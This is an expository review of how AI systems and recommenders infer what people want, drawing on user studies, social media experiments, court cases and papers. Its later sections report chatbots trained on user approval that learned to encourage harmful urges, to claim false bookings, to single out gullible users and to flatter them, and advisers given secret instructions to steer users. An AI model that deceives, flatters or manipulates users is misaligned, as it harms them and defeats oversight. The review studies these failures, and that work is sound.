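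Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the pursuits it had inferred, without knowing which of three versions had produced them. One version used everything, one left out the answers to the twelve questions, and one left out both the answers and the grouping into levels. Accuracy was about the same for all three, with 79–80% of pursuits rated positively. The answers made more difference to whether a pursuit reflected the person's priorities and not just what they happened to have done, with 87% rated positively with the answers and 73% without them. Grouping the evidence into levels made the whole set of pursuits more representative of the person's life.

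This is some of the best evidence for what words can add to a record of behaviour. Both versions had the same screenshots, and adding a few facts about the person's circumstances made the interpretation fit that person better. The interpretation could also go wrong when Tempo gave those facts too much weight. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

The ratings are also weak evidence because several participants accepted flattering descriptions without checking the evidence behind them. Sapkota and colleagues mention the Barnum effect, the tendency to see a vague description of personality as uniquely one's own. Almost anyone might give a high rating to a pursuit such as "building a meaningful career".

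Participants could often tell that a pursuit was wrong but couldn't correct it. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and suggested that the system offer several alternatives. That would make editing easier, but the system's suggestions might influence the answer, as the colleague's question did for Brown's frustrated lawyer.

Being watched also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Their behaviour that week partly expressed who they wanted to be. This could help an assistant learn their reflective preferences, but it would mislead one trying to learn their habits. The effect may not last, since a few participants said their awareness of the system faded, and one forgot it was running.

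### What people will accept an assistant inferring

People who cannot put a goal into words may be glad or alarmed when an assistant infers it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own past conversations. The researchers adapted a method from Shaikh and colleagues, so ChatGPT itself would not necessarily make the same inferences. Each participant rated about twelve inferences. They picked half themselves, and the software picked the rest for being sensitive.

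Most people were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, and had not realised that the system could work this out from what she had typed.

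Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Others were uncomfortable because the inference was wrong. The system had treated a job description that one person pasted in as a fact about that person, and another person's single request as a lasting habit.

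These errors show that saying and doing are harder to tell apart than they seem. A chat history consists of words, but people typed most of them to get something done, not to describe themselves. If the smoker asks a chatbot which shops sell cigarettes late at night, the question is closer to a purchase than to a stated preference, so an assistant that treats it as a stated preference would mistake a craving for a considered opinion.

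People's comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 for the company that runs the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that might act on the person's behalf. Participants felt they had agreed to a bargain with the company but not with anyone else. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their weaknesses. For example, a tobacco company could target someone who is struggling to quit smoking, using the same information that could help an assistant support them.

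Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting people see the evidence for each inference and then correct the inference, limit who can use it, or have it expire. They also recommend asking people to approve each use of an inference by an outside party. These controls could improve the assistant as well as protect privacy, because many of the unwelcome inferences were also wrong or out of date. The study had only 18 participants, most of them very familiar with AI, so it is better evidence of the kinds of objections people have than of how common each one is.

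Screen recording raises the same concerns more sharply. In the email study, Shaikh and colleagues found that 7 of the 180 statements people reviewed from the full system violated their expectations of privacy, despite the filter. One person's model treated a phishing email as a sign of their interests, which suggests that an attacker could change an assistant's model of someone just by emailing them. A participant in the screen study said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Sapkota and colleagues add that a summary of someone's goals may be more sensitive than any of the screenshots behind it, and should be protected like a password.

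### When words and actions disagree

In an earlier version of their study, with 147 participants, Ellis and Huang gave a third copy of Claude both the choices and the instructions. It predicted new choices less accurately than the copy given only the choices, and only slightly more accurately than the copy given only the instructions. The loss of accuracy came from the quarter of cases in which the two sources pointed to different answers. In those cases, Claude mostly followed the instructions, although they were less accurate.

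In the later version, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suspect that the gap comes from how the two companies train their models. If so, the smoker's choice of assistant could affect whether Sunday's resolution is given more weight than Monday's purchase, even if neither company intended to take a position on it.

The PRISM analysis gives another reason for caution, because adding people's stated priorities to their specific comments made predictions slightly worse than using the comments alone. Adding words helped most clearly in Tempo, where the twelve answers described the person's circumstances and so helped the system interpret the record. The lottery instructions and the record, by contrast, were alternative ways to predict the same choices. The two studies also measured success differently. Ellis and Huang checked predictions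 against the next choice, while Sapkota and colleagues asked people whether the description reflected what mattered to them.

Together, these results support using behaviour to learn details that people can't easily describe, such as how they weigh risks or when they like to be interrupted, and using what people say to establish what the behaviour is for. An assistant could learn from the smoker's purchases that cravings are strongest on Monday mornings, but the smoker would have to tell it that they get out of breath playing with their daughter. With both pieces of information, the assistant could suggest a nicotine patch on Sunday night.

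None of these studies tested that kind of help on a habit that people regret. Researchers could start with a small change to the lottery experiment. Two agents, one working from purchases and the other from instructions, would make real decisions for people who want to change a habit. A month later, the researchers would ask those people which decisions they were glad of. The answers would still be statements made away from temptation, so the researchers would have to decide in advance to trust such statements over others.

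## How far social media use departs from what users want

Allcott and colleagues made this kind of decision before they measured social media use. They took the amount of use people would choose in advance as the standard, then ran an experiment to measure how far daily use exceeds it.

They define digital addiction as the combination of *habit formation*, in which using an app more today leads a person to use it more later, and a self-control problem, in which the person uses the app more than they would have chosen beforehand. Becker and Murphy's rational smoker has the habit but no self-control problem.

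### Paying people to use less

The experiment ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Everyone installed an app that recorded, every five seconds, which app was on the screen. The results cover 1,933 people and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these, including 44 minutes in browsers, so "social media" here includes some ordinary web reading.

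The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They announced the offer three weeks before it began and kept recording for six weeks after it ended.

| Period | Cut in daily use, compared with people who had no offer |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | 5 minutes |
| Three weeks of payments | 56 minutes |
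| First three weeks afterwards | 19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes |

The payments cut use by 39%. Use was still 8% lower in the last three weeks, after the payments had ended, which is the evidence for habit formation.

The first row of the table counts against the theory of rational addiction. A person with full foresight would start cutting down as soon as they heard about the offer, because a weaker habit would make the later cut easier. Given how strong the habits were, Allcott and colleagues calculate that such people would have used social media about 16 minutes less a day before the payments began. Participants cut their use by far less than that, and by only about 2 minutes in the second half of the waiting period, when the cut should have been largest. Yet they predicted the effect of the payments almost exactly and expected it to continue after the payments ended, so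 they seem to have known about the habit but not acted on that knowledge.

### Letting people set their own limits

The researchers also gave 60% of participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to set it before they faced the temptation to exceed it. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could then give themselves more time immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others could not extend the limit at all.

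Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but 89% of participants set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone, for which they had been less likely to set limits.

Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. The researchers carried out a few randomly chosen trades, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Because the tool is a commitment device, their willingness to pay for it is some of the best evidence that people see their own use as excessive.

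It is less clear how much of their use they would remove. The limits people set would have cut total phone use by 53 minutes a day if applied without exception to their earlier habits. Use of the six apps fell by much less, mainly because people extended their limits. Someone who sets a limit of 30 minutes on Instagram and then asks for 20 more may be giving in to temptation, or may have found a good reason to stay. This is like the smoker's conflict between Sunday and Monday, and the record of taps on the screen does not resolve it.

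### How the model reaches 31%

Limits cut social media use by 16%, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of it. The 31% figure comes from a model that measures temptation by how much more people value each hour of use at the moment of choice than they would have in advance.

The payments show how strongly people respond to money. An incentive of $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes a day. Limits removed 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, so if use falls in proportion to the incentive, and the limits removed all temptation, the temptation is worth

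24.3/56 × $2.50 ≈ $1.10 an hour

A charge of that size would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen beforehand.

The next step adds habit, which the model represents as a stock, as Becker and Murphy's does:

habit in the next three weeks = 0.30 × (habit now + use now)

Each minute of this stock adds 1.15 minutes to daily use. Allcott and colleagues obtained both numbers from how quickly the effect of the payments faded. If a person's use stays at the same level for long enough, the stock settles at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, of that level, and so adds 1.15 × 0.43, or about 0.49, of it. The same holds for the part of use that temptation causes. Its total is the 24.3 minutes that temptation adds directly, plus the 0.49 of the total that comes from habit:

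total = 24.3 + 0.49 × total

The total is therefore 24.3/0.51, or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

The researchers point out a weakness in this calculation. If habits work as the model assumes, the effect of limits should grow as the old habit fades. On the numbers above, a cut of 24 minutes in the first three weeks should have grown to about 42 minutes by the last three. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. People may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave estimates above 31%, partly because limits that people can extend probably don't remove all temptation. Still, the experiment measured the 16% directly, while the 31% depends on a gradual fading of habit that was not visible in the limits group.

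Both figures also depend on the value judgment that the choice users make in advance is the one that counts. Someone who thinks the choice made in the moment counts instead would accept all the measurements but disagree that they show a problem.

### The people behind the average

Allcott and colleagues published a restatement of the results in June 2026, stressing how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and hardly anyone said too little. Most thought their phone made their life better, while 19% thought it made their life worse.

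Using social media less had only small effects on how people felt. Payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), roughly 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or group training. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, and the effect of limits on the overall index was too small to distinguish from zero. The interventions were short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a year of lower use.

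The estimated loss in money is also small, because people can still get some value from time they did not plan to spend. In the model, the first unplanned minute is worth almost as much as what the person gives up for it, and the last is worth less by $1.10 an hour. The average shortfall is half that, or 55 cents an hour, which comes to about 22 cents a day over 24 minutes.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply today. It took place at the start of the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more, although their answers about 2019 suggest that self-control problems were similar then. Short videos, which may be among the most engaging parts of social media, have since become far more popular. The participants were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults in general, and weighting the results to correct for this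 raised the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal, so offering the tool without this guidance would probably have had a smaller effect.

The model also treats each person separately. Some people stay on a platform only because their friends are there, and would prefer that nobody used it. Their use departs from what they want, but not because they lack self-control, and a personal time limit would not help them.

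The study also did not include anyone under 18. Teenagers may have larger self-control problems than adults, but Allcott and colleagues point out that teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. In that case, researchers may have no advance choice to compare with teenagers' actual use.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Time limits show that people want less social media, but not which posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter chose posts for each user by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply, repost or linger for at least two minutes.

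Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

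Comparing the ranked tweets with the newest ones separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. But this comparison can't rule out that users like the angriest posts from the accounts they follow, and that the ranking finds these posts for them. Asking users about every tweet tests this possibility.

| Outcome | Difference made by the ranking, in standard deviations |
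|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement than when the newest come first. If time spent were a good measure of liking, participants should have clearly preferred the tweets the engagement ranking selected. Overall they preferred those tweets only very slightly, and among political tweets they preferred the ones the ranking had not selected. The ranking also made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

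Milli and colleagues then scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This selection was less partisan than the engagement ranking, and contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety.

However, the feed built on what users said they wanted became less partisan mostly by dropping tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed may therefore show people more of what they already believe.

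In the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, favouring one's own race looked like a reflex that people did not endorse. People may endorse favouring their own party, though, in which case an assistant that follows their considered preferences would reproduce it. The designer would need some other reason to show them opposing views. In the Twitter study, a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, made the feed much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

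These results describe one platform's ranking in early 2023. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have been polite posts from the other political side. Answering questions about a tweet also differs from reading it casually, and some people may have said no to posts they would have enjoyed. The researchers also used GPT-4, a language model, to rate the content of the tweets, and its ratings led to similar conclusions about anger and hostility, but this method could not test what people wanted.

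### The verdict against Meta and Google

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the design of social media had harmed a 20-year-old plaintiff known as Kaley. According to KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

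The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It also found that the companies knew of the danger to minors and failed to warn of it adequately. AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and that two disagreed throughout. The jury set damages at $6 million, half of them punitive, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

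The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health cannot be linked to a single app.

No second jury in Los Angeles has yet ruled on such a claim. A trial over two other teenagers' claims ended in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by nearly every American state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. About 9,800 personal injury cases against the large platforms were still pending in November, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid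 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

The verdict is weaker evidence about what users want than the attention it received would suggest. It concerns one person who began using social media as a small child, and the jury decided on negligence and harm without needing to estimate how much of her use she would have chosen. Settlements are even weaker evidence, since companies also settle to avoid expense and bad publicity.

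Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta told the judge Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to Meta's platforms. Whatever its legal merits, this distinction matters when inferring what users want from viewing time. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, so an extra ten minutes may reflect the video's appeal, or only that continuing required no decision.

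### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders recognises gambling as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction. *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* (Your Local Epidemiologist and Nesi, 2026) describes the dispute over whether social media addiction should be a diagnosis. Some researchers think compulsive use has enough in common with other addictions, including loss of control and continued use despite harm, to justify one. Others reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that key findings have not been replicated, and that many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other difficulties.

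Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist, accepts that infinite scroll and autoplay keep children online for longer, but thinks it misleading to call the average user an addict. She would keep that word for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously damages their lives.

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, of the University of Southern California, surveyed 1,204 American adults who use Instagram. 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that suggested a possible addiction, according to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*. The researchers attribute most excessive use to habit. They also found that thinking of oneself as addicted makes self-control harder and increases guilt, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025).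 News reports may encourage this belief, since American media used "social media addiction" in 4,383 articles over three years and "social media habit" in 50.

In Allcott and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 41% of participants often or always had at least one sign of a more severe addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. But having one sign is a much weaker criterion than having a cluster of symptoms, and the questions covered all phone use, not just social media.

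In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick takes the criticism further and argues that lawsuits and bans aimed at everyone will hurt the many young people whom social media helps. He adds that calling every user an addict makes it harder to find the few who need treatment. These are good reasons not to describe the 31%, which is a share of minutes, as a rate of addiction. Most of those minutes belong to people whom no psychiatrist would diagnose.

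The critics' case is much weaker as evidence that people use social media the way they want to. Someone who automatically opens Instagram in every lift may have no cravings or withdrawal symptoms and still prefer not to open it. If Anderson and Wood are right that habit drives most excessive use, the time people spend is an even weaker guide to what they enjoy, since people can repeat a habit without expecting any pleasure from it.

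### Reading time spent as liking

By the model's estimate, the average participant in the experiment would choose to spend about 105 minutes a day on social media instead of 153. A recommender that assumes people want every minute they spend would therefore overestimate the time they want by nearly half. Subtracting 31% from everyone's total would correct the average but not the estimates for individuals. If two people each spend 153 minutes a day, and one regrets 5 of them while the other regrets 100, the corrected estimate would be 105 wanted minutes for both, when the true figures are 148 and 53.

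Minutes also differ in value for people with no self-control problem. Participants gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they placed little value on much of that time. Someone may value five minutes of messages from a sister more than an hour of videos, but a system that counts time would give the videos twelve times the weight.

The error becomes more serious when a company uses time spent to choose between designs. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive features, which make them want to restrict it. Suppose better recommendations and a more insistent autoplay each add ten minutes a day. A test that measures only time would rate them equally, although users would welcome the first and set tighter limits because of the second. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on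 telling such features apart.

Time spent is better seen as weak evidence of liking than as a sign of regret. Many people were content with how much they used their phones, and Twitter's users slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose. The strength of this evidence depends on the person and the kind of content. For political tweets in the audit, the ranking chose ones that users liked less. A system could find such cases only by comparing time spent with other evidence, such as people's ratings of individual posts or the limits they set for the following day.

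## Whether learning systems change the people they learn from

People who have used a system for months may rate things differently because of it. If designers score the system on what people later do or say, the system can raise its score by giving people what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

### A habit that pays better than the original wish

Suppose someone joins a video service to learn Spanish. Each month, the service recommends either Spanish lessons or arguments between celebrities, and the user rates the month out of 10. At first the user would give the lessons 6 and the arguments 4. But a month of arguments creates a habit, and the user would then give the arguments 9 and the lessons 2.

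The designers train the recommender to earn the highest total rating over two months. Two months of lessons earn 6 + 6 = 12 points, and two months of arguments earn 4 + 9 = 13. Switching halfway earns 10 or 6. The recommender therefore earns the most by showing arguments in both months, ignoring the wish that brought the user to the service. It could learn this by trial and error, without any concept of a habit, because users who saw arguments in the first month would rate arguments higher in the second. The problem arises even though the system is scored on satisfaction rather than engagement.

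Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of such cases. In their model, which Russell helped to develop, the reward parameters θ can change at every step, unlike in the standard assistance game, and the system's actions affect how they change. Here θ covers anything that influences how a person evaluates things, including beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise

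Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

which scores each step by the person's state of mind at that step. They prove a result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the system could earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, and it plans far enough ahead, its best policy is to bring about the change.

A recommender that planned only one month at a time would show the Spanish lessons, because 6 is more than 4. But planning less far ahead can cause other problems, such as clickbait, which earns a click now but makes users trust the service less later. Only a system that plans further ahead would account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

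A recommender can also change people when this does not benefit it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender that treats each user's tastes as fixed, although they drift towards whatever it shows. Under some conditions it still learns what users like. But the more it sticks to its current best guess instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise users' tastes. The model assumes this drift, so it can show what the drift would lead to, but not how strong it is in real life.

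### Which version of the person to serve

A designer who knows that preferences can change has to choose which preferences to use for scoring. In the Spanish example, this choice determines what the recommender does.

| Preferences used for scoring | Two months of lessons | Two months of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| The user's at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
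| The user's at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Using the earlier preferences gives the right answer here, but it also holds people to views they might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that acted on Charlie's original preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

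Serving earlier preferences doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave people as they are. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to take up poetry. He finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him because he used to want to be a poet.

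The argument for later preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. But a system scored this way gains the most from changing people, as the 18 in the table suggests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up happy with her fast food and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

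A third option is to use corrected preferences, such as those a person would have without known biases. This requires a normative assumption, which a description of how preferences change cannot supply. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if a recommender turned him into a believer. The first one it shows him loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step on. Most people would object to this, but many would approve if the conspiracy theories were operas that Bob would learn to love, even though the numbers would be the same.

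Designers could instead use the preferences a person would have developed without the system. But people can drift into bad habits unaided, and tutors and therapists are useful partly because they change people. Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. The Spanish learner might welcome clearer sound both before and after forming the habit, so the service could improve the sound. In Bob's case, the system could not act under this rule. They compare eight standards in total and find that each either allows influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

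In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should govern how people's preferences change instead of choosing one version of the person to satisfy. They say that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. Even making a choice can alter preferences, because people tend to value an option more once they have picked it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. They therefore want designers to make sure that people's values develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation, and that leave people better able to cope with uncertainty.

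Alice might relax her diet because her doctor gave her good news or because her assistant talked her out of her worries. Requiring people to be well informed would distinguish the two cases, but requiring only their endorsement would not, since she would approve of the change in both. Some other tests, such as coherence, are less helpful, because a committed conspiracy theorist may have more coherent views than someone with doubts. Kanwal and Tran point out that health workers already treat preferences for smoking as a legitimate target for intervention, because addiction and misinformation help to shape them. Becker and Murphy's rational smoker would not accept that description, so somebody still has to decide when it applies.

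### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Until 2024, most of the evidence on these incentives came from theory and from recommender systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then used the new version in the next round.

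| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool is broken | Claim to have booked it, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
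| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Similar behaviour emerged in another model family, Gemma-2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in the susceptible 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned it the highest possible score, because each group received the kind of reply it rated well. The chatbot still learned to target users this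 way when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

Such targeting is hard to detect. This version scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking.

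The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training on approval can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that chatbots change what people want. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the chatbot was mostly exploiting weaknesses its users already had. The advice setting comes closest to showing a change in what people want, because those users were undecided. But the researchers assumed that these users would enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly, a set-up the researchers call unrealistic.

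A related failure reached a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

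Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. But the episode does show that users can approve of a model that is bad for them, so a company that relies on their approval may miss the problem. Sycophancy also remains common. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* describes research from November 2026 by University College London for UNESCO. Models answered simple questions about climate science correctly about 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing correct answers. All 15 models in that test eventually gave way. The researchers attribute this partly to training that rewards agreeable replies.

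People also find it hard to tell when a chatbot is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers increased the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

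In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one version of the dishonest adviser helpful and 79% called a version with extra persuasion techniques helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Training on these answers would therefore have favoured the neutral adviser, though only modestly. The danger is greater where bad advice pleases people more than good advice, as it did for the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' study.

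### What Meta's Muse records about its users

An assistant can exploit a person's susceptibilities only if it can recognise them, and personal agents now collect information that would make them easier to recognise. Meta released its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (The Indian Express, *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*). Muse can read a person's email and Instagram account, order groceries and cancel subscriptions. By mid-November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times (Reuters, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*).

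TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), by Harry Booth, gives the most detailed account of how Muse works, based on internal instructions that users can open in its file browser. Muse updates its profiles of the user and of people who appear in the user's chats and emails every hour, and analyses the day's conversations every night. Meta directs it to infer users' goals, including those they "have not said out loud", and to notice which kinds of prompt work on them. The instructions include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

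Agents also pass on what they learn. Meta instructs them to remove names and other identifying details, then share general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive. A nudge that works on one user could therefore affect how Muse approaches millions of others.

Meta did not dispute these findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to people in order to be a helpful assistant, and that users decide how much access it has and can tell it to forget things. The company said it uses the anonymised lessons to improve the whole product and does not send them directly from one user's agent to another's. It also said it does not share Muse's data with its advertising system. Arab48's *ميوز" من "ميتا" ينشئ ملفات تفصيلية عن أفراد العائلة والأصدقاء والزملاء* (2026) adds that, unless the user opts out, Meta may train its models on conversations and task records after removing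 basic identifying information.

An independent researcher, Karan Joshi, also extracted instructions from Muse by asking it to copy its own files. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* reports that the instructions tell Muse to rely on evidence and to leave gaps in a profile instead of inventing details. This should make the profiles more accurate, which would make Muse better at both helping and influencing people.

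None of this is evidence that Muse has changed what anyone wants. The instructions show that it can look for effective nudges, but whether this helps users depends on what Meta counts as effective. If Muse, like Coco, counted every accepted offer as a success, an accepted offer of cigarettes would count as much as an accepted late-night reminder about nicotine patches.

Meta also tells Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with users by noticing inside jokes and shared memories. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations, suggests that some closeness may develop anyway. As the sessions went on, participants felt closer to a chatbot, found it more useful and told it more about themselves, to a similar extent in every experimental group. The study does not establish whether feeling closer made people disclose more. If closeness does have that effect, an agent that builds a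 relationship would also learn more about how to persuade its user.

### How much covert persuasion changes opinions

The best direct test of slow, hidden influence found a very small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

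| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. When persuasion does occur, it tends to fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 12.9 points that shrank to 1.9 among the same people five to ten months later.

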